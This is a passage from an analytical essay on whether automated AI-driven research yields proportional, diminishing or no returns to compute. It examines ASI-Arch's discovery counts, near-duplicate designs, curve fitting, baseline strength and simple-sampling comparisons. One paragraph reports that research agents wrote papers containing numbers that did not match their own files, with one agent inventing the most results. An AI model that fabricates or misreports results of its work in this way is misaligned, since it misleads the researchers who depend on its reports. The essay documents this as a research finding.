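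Setting more than eight records also doesn't prove that the language models learned anything. The figure of eight assumes independent trials, but ASI-Arch built new designs from old ones, and a new design can inherit its parent's strengths. In the extreme case of a random walk, each score equals the previous score plus a random change that is equally likely to be positive or negative. A walk of 1,773 steps sets nearly 50 records on average, although it has no tendency to rise. So a record count should be compared with the count from a simpler search that also builds on its own results, as well as with the count from independent trials.

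### Near-duplicates

Inheritance also affects a count with a fixed bar, because once a design is comfortably ahead of DeltaNet, many small variations on it will be ahead too, and each can count as a new discovery. Xu and colleagues report in *ASI-Evolve* that 78% of the high-performing designs from the second half of the ASI-Arch search were improvements on designs found before round 900. Some of those improvements may have been important, but a design that adds nothing to its parent can also pass the bar, and the total of 105 does not show how many designs were of each kind.

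The published list gives some reason for concern. The revision's table has 105 rows but only 100 different names. AdaptiveFusionNet appears three times, and FusionGate-X, FusionGate-XL and FusionGateX appear twice each. The five repeated entries may not be duplicate discoveries, since two designs with the same name can have different code. Some designs with different names may also be close variants, such as FusionGate-MS, FusionGate-MS3 and FusionGate-MS3E-Hybrid, and more than half of all the names contain "gate".

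ASI-Arch checked for repeated ideas by comparing the written motivations for designs, so two proposals with different explanations could pass and still have very similar code. *ASI-Evolve* describes a consistent theme in five leading designs, which all adjust how much information goes through each path according to the input. These are five discoveries if each architecture counts separately, but grouping designs by their main idea might reduce them to one.

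Ecologists have a standard way to deal with repeats. If they set traps in a forest every night, the number of insects caught may rise in a straight line, but the number of species rises more and more slowly as familiar ones turn up again. A graph of the second number is called a species-accumulation curve. If there are S equally common species, the expected number of different species after n catches is

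S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^n)

Suppose a search could find 100 distinct ideas, all equally easy to find. Its first 105 finds would include about 65 of them, and the next 105 would add only about 23 more. Doubling the number of finds would therefore increase the number of distinct ideas by about a third. In practice, some ideas are easier to find than others, which makes repeats more common.

The same methods can estimate how much novelty remains. The share of catches whose species has appeared only once is a rough estimate of the chance that the next catch will be a new species. If each name in the ASI-Arch table counts as a species, 96 of the 105 finds belong to a species that appears only once, so about 91% of further finds should have new names. However, the language models that produced the designs also named them, so a new name may not mean a new idea. A better test would group the designs by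 what their code does, using a rule that the researchers set before looking at the results. Xu and colleagues have already sorted about 5,000 component choices into 40 categories, which could help with this grouping.

### What a steady pass rate does show

Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that the pass rate p need not stay constant, so a straight line still shows that the search has not run out of passing designs. Suppose the search could reach only 150 passing designs and never repeated one. By the time it had found 105, the pass rate would have fallen to 30% of its starting level. The first half of the search would have produced about 68 finds and the second half about 37, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A count that stays level from batch to batch is therefore evidence that the supply of passing designs is much larger than the number found so far.

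That is useful to know, and for some purposes the plain count is the right one. A company that searches its software for security flaws wants to find all of them, including the minor ones, so it would want to know that another month of searching would turn up as many as the last. The reply is weaker for ASI-Arch, because if small variations count as new discoveries, the supply is practically unlimited. A steady pass rate would then show that language models can keep producing variations, but it would show little about whether good new ideas are still available.

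A straight line also does not support the claim that ASI-Arch got better at designing networks, since improvement alone should have curved the line upwards. A growing shortage of easy finds could have cancelled out the improvement, but the line would also be straight if neither had occurred.

### The count a paper should report

The researchers should fix the bar, and the rule for grouping near-duplicates, before the search begins. If they can't verify every candidate that passes the first test, they should verify a random sample and estimate the total from it. If 105 of 150 randomly chosen candidates had passed verification, for example, the estimate for all 1,350 would be 945, with a margin of error of about 100. Verifying more candidates would then make the estimate more precise without systematically raising it. The researchers could still draw a separate list of the best designs from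 the most promising candidates.

The horizontal axis should show all the compute used, including verification and failed runs. For each equal block of compute, the paper should report the number of trials, the number of distinct designs that beat the original baseline, and the number that beat the previous record by more than seed noise could explain. It should also report the size of each new record's improvement. The number of distinct new records per block is the best single measure for a claim that research keeps advancing as compute grows, because loosening the criteria for a discovery or renaming an old idea can't raise it.

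## The view that more compute helps but with diminishing returns

People who take the middle position accept that the number of discoveries can rise linearly while the best design hardly improves. They think extra compute usually brings some improvement, but that each further improvement needs more compute than the last, and that how much more depends on the task, the language model and how the search works. If they are right, a laboratory could measure how improvement slows in one search and use that curve to plan a somewhat longer version of it, but the curve would be little help in planning a search on another task or with a better model.

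### Smooth curves from repeated attempts

The best-known example of smooth returns comes from giving a model the same problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each math or programming problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On a set of real software bugs, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. For many combinations of model and task, the logarithm of coverage approximately followed a power law in the number of attempts.

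This is puzzling, because a single problem does not behave that way. With a success chance of p per attempt, the chance of having no solution after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to the mixture of easy and hard problems. The easy ones drop out within a few attempts, and later gains come from harder and harder ones. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share still unsolved after many attempts is roughly

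C / k^b

where C is a constant. In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). That leaves 9% of problems after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. With more very hard problems, b might be 0.5, and ten times as many attempts would then remove only about two thirds of the problems that remained.

Coverage can improve smoothly and predictably even though the model learns nothing between attempts. The exponent depends on the model and the set of problems, so a harder set would have a different one. The result also depends on having an automatic check for correct answers. When Brown and colleagues instead picked answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts. A search for new network designs has no list of correct answers, and the only way to check a design is to do another training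 run.

### Searches that stop improving

An automated search usually pursues one open-ended goal and builds new candidates on old ones, so the best score so far is more natural to plot. Xu and colleagues reran ASI-Arch several times, for 120 results each, and in one run the best score did not change between result 20 and at least result 100. Luck alone could explain this plateau, so it doesn't show that the search had run out of ideas. If results are independent and the search gets no better at producing them, the best of the first 100 has a one in five chance of being among the first 20, so one such plateau among several reruns would be unremarkable.

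Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, because they tested what happens when a stalled search gets more budget. Their four tasks were a programming contest, a route puzzle, a short program for a simulated processor, and a script that trains a small language model for five minutes. Progress slowed for a single agent, for a group of four independent agents, and for a team of four that could see one another's candidate solutions. Over the second half of their budget, the independent agents raised their average best score in the contest by only 1.2%.

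The researchers then took stalled searches on the contest problem and let every agent make 30 more proposals. In one version, the agents continued with their full history. In the other, new agents started with only the best candidate so far.

| Search | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting | Cost of restarting, relative to continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | 52% |
| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | 51% |
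| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | 62% |

Each gain is an average of only three runs, and the team's gains after restarting had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, so the ranking of the three restarted searches is uncertain. The evidence that restarting helps is stronger, because it did better in every set-up and at a lower cost.

The agents' behaviour explains much of the plateau. In the contest, they changed about 100 lines of code at a time at first, but only a few by the end. On the processor task, single agents finished 532 of 763 turns without producing a candidate, nearly always after declaring a plateau. One agent declared 1,710 clock cycles the "practical limit" but later got down to 1,644, and a team with restarts reached 1,077. Anyone who had fitted a ceiling to the first agent's curve would have mistaken a fault in the search for a limit of the task.

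Returns still diminished with each restart. The team's average contest score rose by 11.2% after the first restart, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third.

### Telling the curves apart

A claim about returns to compute usually amounts to one of three curves. Here y is the score and n is the amount of compute, in equal steps:

- Linear, y = a + bn. Every step adds the same amount.
- Logarithmic, y = a + b ln n. Every doubling adds the same amount, and there is no ceiling.
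- Saturating, y = a − b·r^n, with r between 0 and 1. Every step adds a fixed fraction r of what the previous step added, and the score approaches a ceiling at a.

All three curves can fit a short range well, so the better test is to fit each one to the early data, predict the rest, and compare the errors.

The team results from Tan and colleagues provide a small example. Three restarts divided each search into four rounds. The average contest score, in thousands, was 931 after the first round, 1,035 after the second and 1,085 after the third. The gains were 104 and 50, so the saturating curve fitted to these three scores has r = 50/104, or 0.48. It predicts a further gain of 24 and a fourth-round score of 1,109. The best-fitting straight line predicts 1,171, and the best-fitting logarithmic curve predicts 1,128. The actual score was 1,103. The table repeats this comparison for the other tasks.

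| Task | Linear forecast | Logarithmic forecast | Saturating forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest (thousands of points) | 1,171 | 1,128 | 1,109 | 1,103 |
| Processor program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,048 | 1,079 | 1,105 | 1,097 |
| Route puzzle (points) | 82.3 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.961 |

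On the puzzle, the second gain was larger than the first, so the saturating curve had no slowdown to fit and became a straight line. The straight line did worst or tied for worst on all four tasks, which counts against proportional growth. These results don't show whether the logarithmic or the saturating curve is right, since each was closest on two tasks. In the contest, the final scores of the three runs had a standard deviation of 50, larger than the gap between the two curves' forecasts. A longer search would separate them better, since by round 8 the logarithmic curve for the contest reaches about 1,226, while the saturating curve is still at about 1,130.

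A bend that improves the fit can even make the forecast worse, as *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* found. The paper studies small programs that search for equations that always hold in arithmetic, logic or list processing, and it contrasts their growth with ASI-Arch's straight line. Suppose a program has found N rules and each rule covers a small fraction μ of all possible candidates. If the rules cover candidates independently, the chance that a new candidate is not already covered is (1 − μ)^N, or about e^(−μN). This gives the growth equation

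dN/dt = K·N^k·e^(−μN)

Here t is the number of search steps, K sets the overall speed, and N^k accounts for a larger collection supplying more material for new candidates. The collection grows as a power law at first, then slows as N approaches 1/μ. Nothing comparable slows ASI-Arch's count, because near-duplicates can count as finds.

In each of five 500-step runs, a saturating curve fitted the complete data better than a plain power law. But when both curves were fitted to only the first 100 steps, the power law predicted the other 400 better in every run, and the saturating curve's typical error was between 1.8 and 22 times as large. The runs had probably ended at about the point where the slowdown was due to begin, so the early data could not show where the ceiling was.

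The same test favored different curves for two libraries of computer-checked mathematics. The saturating curve, fitted to the first 30 months of Mathlib, predicted the next 30 months with a typical error of 3,279 files, against 23,896 for the power law. Even the smaller error was large, since the library had only about 9,700 files at the end. For Mathematical Components, an older library, the power law's typical error was 471 changes. The saturating curve's was 31,704, about ten times the number of changes in the library's whole history. People wrote most of this material, and the curves track growth over months rather than compute, so these results are more useful as a lesson about forecasting than as evidence about compute.

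The units of the vertical axis also need to be chosen in advance, because they affect how sharply the curve bends. The processor task starts from a reference program that takes 147,734 cycles. The team's first round cut this by more than 99%, and all later rounds together saved 134 cycles. Measured in cycles, returns fell steeply after the first round. Measured as the percentage reduction since the previous round, the later rounds still achieved 7.0%, 2.6% and 1.6%. A genuine plateau would be flat in any units.

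### Returns for different models

*From Search to Research* compared nine language models in a search for financial factors, which are formulas that rank shares by their expected return. Each model worked on the same 50 tasks with the same tools for ten iterations, and the researchers repeated every task five times. After each iteration, an independent evaluator scored the current factor on a period of market data that the agent had not seen.

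All nine models scored higher after ten iterations than after three, but their patterns of improvement differed. Claude Opus 5's gains slowed, with its score rising from 75.5 points at iteration 3 to 87.7 at iteration 6 and 92.5 at iteration 10. MiniMax-M3 improved almost linearly over the same iterations, from 37.4 to 45.3 to 56.0. DeepSeek-V3.1 jumped from 13.9 to 33.5 and then stopped improving.

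On these figures, the forecasting test uses the scores at iterations 3 and 6 to predict the score at iteration 10. On average, a straight line misses by 9.4 points, a logarithmic curve by 5.3, and the simplest forecast, that the score stays at its iteration 6 level, by 6.7. Each method is the most accurate for three of the nine models. The logarithmic curve is therefore the best single choice for all the models, but another method is more accurate for most of them.

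When score is plotted against cost instead of iterations, Claude Opus 5's gains fall from 0.78 points per yuan between iterations 3 and 6 to 0.10 after that, while those of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much cheaper model, rise from 7.6 to 13.4. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 83.4 after ten iterations at 3.25 yuan per task, while Claude Opus 5 had used 53 yuan to reach 75.5 at iteration 3. For a fixed budget, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the shape of either curve.

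How a search divides its iterations also matters. Several parallel searches did better than one long search with the same total number of iterations, which the researchers attribute to broader coverage of possible factors. The four independent agents in Tan and colleagues' experiments likewise beat a single agent on three tasks, but gained nothing on the small language model.

### The rising cost of a month-long search

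Real research projects last longer than ten iterations, and people can change the method along the way. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-day entry in a public competition to predict how unfamiliar human cell lines respond when scientists suppress particular genes. The organisers accepted only two submissions a day, so the system scored its 4,550 experiments with its own approximation of the official grader.

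The official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, at an estimated total cost of $7,703. The first $1,220 or so brought the score to 0.1787, at about $170 for each gain of 0.01. After that, a gain of 0.01 cost about $1,080, more than six times as much. A saturating curve fitted to 41 submissions predicts a score of about 0.27 if spending doubled. Each further gain of 0.01 would then cost roughly $2,100, about twice as much as before. The competition closed before anyone could test this forecast.

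Other things changed during the month besides spending. The largest single gain, 0.0448, came after the lead researcher remarked that one of the grader's six measures had always been zero. That score therefore gave the search no information about whether a change had made the measure better or worse. Once the system started tracking the raw error behind it, the search found a better model within a few days. Human effort also had diminishing returns, since the researcher sent about 11.5 steering messages per 0.01 gain early on and 19.1 towards the end. The curve therefore describes the return on the whole project, and GPU time made up only 52% of the cost. If a team had noticed the zero measure on the first day, its curve would have started steeper and probably bent more sharply.

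### When more effort changes little

Compute can also go into thinking about experiments instead of running more of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how efficiently a model chooses experiments. The model describes each experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out on one GPU, and the model decides what to try next. The model's compute multiplier is the GPU time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum.

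Jaffe and Sherburn then required the model to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as it was at maximum effort, so it could reach the same score with about 28% less experimental compute, but the total cost of a run rose by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a doubling. The experiment supports the idea that thinking can replace some experiments, but it is too imprecise to show whether the extra thinking was worth the money.

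Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, found that agents' scores had almost no relation to the compute or steps they used. They turned published papers into 1,000 research tasks, called Scientist World, and tested leading models on ten of the less expensive ones. The models' methods usually beat the method in the original paper. But across all runs, compute hours explained 0% of the variation in scores, and the number of steps explained 2%.

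This result shows that longer runs were not generally better, but it doesn't show whether a larger budget would have improved a particular run. All the models had the same compute budget, and each agent decided how much of it to use. An agent may work longer because a task is going badly, or stop early because its first idea worked. Either pattern would hide a real benefit from extra work. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to assign budgets at random.

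Only one of five agents in *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improved when it could choose how to divide its compute. The benchmark normally lets an agent train a language model of 345 million parameters three times before submitting a method. For five tasks, the researchers let the agent divide the compute for the first two runs as it liked. It could test ideas on models as small as 51 million parameters, with enough compute for about 13 such runs, each on as much text as a full-size run. The agent that improved, GPT-5.4, used little of this budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse.

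Elsewhere in the benchmark, Lyu and colleagues let a model make many independent first proposals or gave it more rounds of experiments. Both often raised the best score on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, the best score stayed below that of the strongest human method. In two searches that used more elaborate procedures, scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in a hidden one, so a graph of the visible scores would not have shown the decline.

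Faster hardware did not fix the main problem, poor experiments, in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' (2026) *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. Three agents wrote 117 computer science papers, each from idea to finished text. For the eight topics that needed a GPU, the researchers repeated the work on an H100, a faster chip with 80 GB of memory instead of 48, and concluded that compute was not the bottleneck. Some tests were too small, some left out parts of the plan, and some papers reported numbers that did not match the agents' own files. A faster chip will not improve the research of an agent that leaves computing time unused and makes up results. Kimi Code, the agent with the most invented results, took about four hours per paper, while Claude Code took thirteen.

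### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how long each study ran its agents. The agents in the financial study were mostly still improving after ten iterations, even though they carried their full history. The agents that stalled in the experiments by Tan and colleagues had typically made dozens of proposals. Ten iterations may be too few to reach a plateau, in which case the two results are compatible.

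The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. In *MLS-Bench*, an agent may change only one component of a system, and the data and training procedure are fixed. Entrants in the cell competition could add new datasets, which contributed to several of their later gains. This may be why Wang and colleagues saw no clear ceiling after a month, while the *MLS-Bench* agents hit one quickly. Results are also much easier to check in some tasks than in others. A simulated processor counts cycles exactly and with almost no compute, so an agent can test many bad ideas. When every check is a long training run, more compute helps only an agent that can choose informative experiments.

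That ability has been improving fast. Jaffe and Sherburn measured compute multipliers of 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.21 for GPT-5.4, two of the agents in the *MLS-Bench* budget test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, well above the human experts. Newer models also make better use of the end of a long run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 of their 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Returns levelled off early for the spring 2026 models, but they may therefore last longer for their successors. Nobody has repeated the budget test with the newer models.

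The near-proportional growth that Weng and colleagues reported for DeepScientist is compatible with diminishing returns, because their GPUs worked on different weaknesses, whereas most of the searches above put all their compute into one problem. A laboratory can get steady returns overall by moving to new problems as returns on the old ones fall, as long as equally promising problems remain.

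## Whether the baselines are strong enough

Researchers count a candidate as a discovery if it beats an existing design, so the count depends on which design they choose. To show that the search method works, they also need to compare it with a simpler method given the same budget. They can get one of these comparisons right and the other wrong. A search might find designs that are better than the best human ones, even though random sampling would have found equally good designs. Or it might easily outperform random sampling but find only designs that beat a weak or badly tuned model.

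### ASI-Arch against three human designs

In their revision, Xu and colleagues trained ASI-Arch's five leading designs at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, alongside DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. The table shows these three human designs and the best new one, FusionGatedFIRNet. The third column excludes the BoolQ and QA4MRE benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy, 14 benchmarks | Average without BoolQ and QA4MRE | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) |
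|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 51.16 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 51.45 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 51.64 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | 52.31 | 15.77 |

The headline figure of "nearly three times" compares FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet, 0.97 points, with Mamba2's, 0.34 points. The ratio is fragile because Mamba2's lead is so small. If Mamba2 had scored 0.2 points higher, the ratio would be 1.8, and if it had scored 0.2 points lower, about 7. FusionGatedFIRNet leads Mamba2, the strongest human design in the table, by 0.63 points. Of the other four new designs, three lead Mamba2 by 0.10 to 0.41 points and one is behind it.

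The odd result in ASI-Arch's table is that Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet as an improvement on DeltaNet and reported that it consistently did better than both DeltaNet and Mamba2, including in language modelling and common-sense reasoning. There were exceptions, such as the easiest retrieval test with 8,000 tokens of text, where DeltaNet found the hidden item 98.8% of the time and Gated DeltaNet 91.8%. But Gated DeltaNet was clearly better overall, which is the opposite of the order in ASI-Arch's table.

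Noise is the most likely reason that Gated DeltaNet's average was lower than DeltaNet's. Gated DeltaNet did better on nine of the 14 benchmarks and had lower perplexity on both of the texts that Xu and colleagues used. Its average was lower because it scored 6.6 points worse on BoolQ and 5 points worse on QA4MRE. QA4MRE has only 120 questions, so 5 points is six questions. The right answer to about 62% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions is yes, and all three human designs scored below 62%, so for models of this size BoolQ mostly measures how often a model answers yes. Without these two benchmarks, Gated DeltaNet's average is 0.29 points higher than DeltaNet's.

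A short training run could also have hurt Gated DeltaNet if its gates become useful only late in training. Xu and colleagues' results from smaller models are evidence against this. At 340 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet was 0.94 points ahead after training on only one billion tokens, far fewer per parameter than at the larger size.

Poor tuning is harder to rule out. Every model in the ASI-Arch experiments trained with the same peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a rate that suits one design may make another perform worse. Shared settings favour the new designs, because ASI-Arch picked its winners from 1,773 candidates tested under those settings and so selected designs that suit them, while the human designs had no equivalent chance to be fitted to them.

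The baseline's loss varies considerably between experiments in Xu and colleagues' paper. In the list of 105 discoveries, DeltaNet has a training loss of 4.5749 at 20 million parameters and one billion tokens. In a later experiment at the same nominal size and token count, its loss is 4.3861. Only 40 of the 100 discoveries with a listed loss at this size are below 4.3861. The other 60 aren't necessarily worse than DeltaNet, because the new designs would probably have done better in the later set-up too. But some difference in code or settings lowered DeltaNet's loss by more than most of the discoveries did.

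The count of discoveries is just as sensitive to the baseline. At 340 million parameters, a design had to beat Gated DeltaNet's score of 42.10 to count as a discovery. If better tuning had raised that score by 1.5 points, only 45 of the 105 discoveries would have passed. The list also has no result for Mamba2, the best of the three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters.

FusionGatedFIRNet may still be a good design. Its perplexity on WikiText is 5% lower than Mamba2's, and perplexity is less noisy than accuracy on a few hundred questions because it averages over many tokens. Its lead in accuracy is harder to trust because it's about as large as the unexplained gap between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

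### What the new designs cost to train

Xu and colleagues compared designs trained on the same amount of text, however long that took. DeltaNet trained at 5,063 tokens per second. The five new designs trained at 3,426 to 4,168, which is 18% to 32% slower, and used 42% to 99% more memory. They also processed prompts at little more than half DeltaNet's speed. The efficiency table numbers the five designs instead of naming them, so a reader can't tell how slow the best one is.

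An equal-compute comparison gives each design the same computing budget, so a slower design trains on less text. In the time DeltaNet takes to train on 15 billion tokens, the new designs would train on 10.2 to 12.3 billion. Using the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found for how language-model loss falls with compute, a cut in compute of that size would raise the loss by about 1% to 2%. On WikiText, the new designs' losses are 0.7% to 2.7% lower than DeltaNet's. An equal-compute comparison could therefore remove most of a typical finalist's advantage, though the best one would probably keep some.

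This estimate is rough because Kaplan and colleagues studied ordinary attention and assumed a good split of compute between parameters and text. Comparing designs by training time may also be unfair to new ones, because experts have spent years making the code for DeltaNet and Mamba2 run fast on GPUs, while a language model wrote the code for the new designs in one go. Counting arithmetic operations avoids that problem but doesn't show when a design needs few operations and still runs slowly, so a good comparison uses both measures.

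### A search with a newer baseline and equal compute

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, from October 2026, did use both. Its baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, was also more recent. Gated DeltaNet-2 separately controls how much old content to erase from memory and how much new content to write, while earlier designs used a single number for both. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) had compared it with Mamba2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and KDA at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and found it the strongest overall.

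The search used sixteen AI researchers, all copies of GPT-6 Astra. Each had a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or computer memory systems, and kept private notes on its own experiments. A scheduler chose who would propose the next idea, favouring researchers with good records but also giving chances to those who had tried little. Two reviewers could reject a proposal before training. An approved design had to take less than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, and its training text depended on its cost:

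tokens = C / F

C is a fixed number of arithmetic operations, the same for every design, and F is the number that the design needs per token.

Each candidate's utility, U, was its average improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 in three areas: predicting text, common-sense questions and retrieving items hidden in a long text. A researcher earned a reward of

max(0, U of the new design − U of the best design so far)

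so a design that beat the original baseline but not the current record earned nothing.

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the baseline's memory that stores information useful for any query. The rest of the memory handles what the vector can't predict. The researchers then trained Context-First DeltaNet and three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters with the same compute.

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | WikiText perplexity | Common-sense accuracy | Hidden-item retrieval | Retrieval from real documents |
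|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| KDA | 99.2 | 16.05 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 87.2 | 15.74 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

When the comparison accounted for its extra computation, Gated DeltaNet-2 did worse than the older Gated DeltaNet on common-sense questions and real documents, but still did better on perplexity and finding hidden items. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' equal-token results had suggested it would do better on all of these. Part of the change is probably noise, because BoolQ alone accounts for about three quarters of the common-sense gap.

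Context-First DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet-2 need almost exactly the same computation per token, so comparing them at equal tokens also compares them at equal compute. That makes Context-First DeltaNet's 2% lower perplexity fairly convincing. Its lead in hidden-item retrieval is not convincing, because each model won six of the 14 test conditions and they tied on the other two.

The winner looked better in the search's own scores than in later tests. During the search, accuracy at finding hidden items rose from 28.9% for the baseline to 50.0% for the winner. To save time, that test gave the models the first token of the answer and, at every later step, the correct earlier tokens. When the same 150-million-parameter models had to write the answers themselves, the baseline scored 25.8% and the winner 29.8%. In one condition, with about 4,000 tokens of text, the winner's score dropped from 98%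 to 1%.

This design is much stricter than ASI-Arch's, but it still has gaps. All the models used the same optimizer settings and the paper lists only one random seed, so the comparison controls for neither tuning nor noise. The paper also tests three simpler versions of the team. The best utility was 0.54 without the background profiles, 0.56 without private memory and 0.76 when researchers took turns, compared with 1.04 for the full team. Each version ran once. None of the simpler versions just asked a model for many independent ideas, so the paper doesn't show how much the full team adds over that kind of search.

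### Simple sampling on nine mathematics problems

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran that kind of test on nine open mathematics problems. In each, a program outputs a list of numbers, and a checker turns the list into a score. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system under test was ShinkaEvolve, which repeatedly edits its better programs, keeps several separate populations and has dozens of settings. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with two much simpler searches:

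- Independent sampling gives a language model the same prompt again and again, up to 2,000 times, and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then asks for 20 more while showing the model three random programs from the previous round that ran successfully. It doesn't favour the high scorers. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

Each search had a budget of $20 per problem for language models from the Gemini 2.5 family, and all used the same prompts, which gave few hints. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. The average ranks were 1.8 for sequential sampling, 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.3 for independent sampling. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the difference between the first two ranks isn't meaningful. The results show that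 ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery gave it no large advantage at this budget, even though Gideoni and colleagues had adjusted some of its settings to help it. The evidence for purely independent sampling is weaker, because it lost more often than it won.

The prompt may have mattered more than the method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes two hints, the best known result and a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Three runs with each prompt are too few to establish the size of the effect, since chance alone would produce a split this favourable to the hints about one time in five. The two simple searches did worse with the same hints than without them. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to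 correct its particular mistakes. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt therefore partly measures how good the prompts are.

Changing how a problem was formulated helped more than any search. The uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems, concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. Earlier mathematicians had reached 0.3523, where lower is better, by adjusting a formula with a few coefficients. All three searches improved this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the formula to make it numerically stable and allowed about twice as many coefficients. All three searches then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large, which shows that the human experts' formula had been limiting them.

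A search can stop improving because people have defined its problem too narrowly, and more compute won't help until somebody redefines it. A burst of discoveries after that change would look like a result of added compute on a graph that plotted only discoveries against compute.

### An elaborate research loop against fresh attempts

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) is unusual because its author set out to show that a research method worked and then published evidence against it. Smith built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. The agent's task was to write a program that finds short DNA patterns where proteins attach. On data for 132 proteins, the agent's program averaged 0.842 and STREME, a standard tool, averaged 0.803, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection is 1.

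The discovery beat the model baseline, a respected human-written program. Smith then asked whether the scientific method contributed to this result. He registered a plan in advance and, with some later additions, tested ten versions of the agent, each in ten runs of 15 programs. For the search baseline, the same language model made fresh attempts with no memory of earlier ones. The best score in 15 attempts averaged about 0.846 on the training benchmark.

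The full method averaged 0.803 and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat fresh attempts made with a prompt that left out the scientific method. The best version averaged 0.891 and gave the agent only the problem, the scoring rules, a starting program and its last attempt. This minimal loop clearly beat fresh attempts on the training benchmark, but not on real DNA from 53 proteins not used in training, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best fresh attempt scored 0.876.

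Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what a model already knows. The experiment is too narrow to support that in general, because it used one task and one model, GLM-4.7, which is well behind the best current ones. With ten runs per version, it also couldn't reliably detect differences of less than about 0.06 between versions. It does solidly support the narrower claim that an agent can carry out all the steps of research, produce a useful program, and still do no better than cheaper guessing.

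Smith also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code, on the same problem. It reached 0.850 on the real DNA within 10 evaluations, then improved by only 0.012, peaking at 0.862 after about 1,000.

### ASI-Arch against OpenEvolve

Xu and colleagues respond to the objection that a simpler search would have done as well by comparing ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve. They gave each system the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 120 attempts to improve DeltaNet at 20 million parameters.

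| Search | Attempts that gave a valid design | Largest reduction in loss | Largest relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 37.4% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 8.3% | 0.9% | 6.2% |

ASI-Arch was clearly better at producing working code. This matters in architecture research, where one mistake can ruin a training run, but the mathematics problems hardly test it. When Gideoni and colleagues tried their two simple searches, independent and sequential sampling, on machine-learning competitions, the first programs almost never ran, so they had to add a debugging step to both. Even then, independent sampling matched or beat a specialised system in only two of ten competitions, while sequential sampling did so in six.

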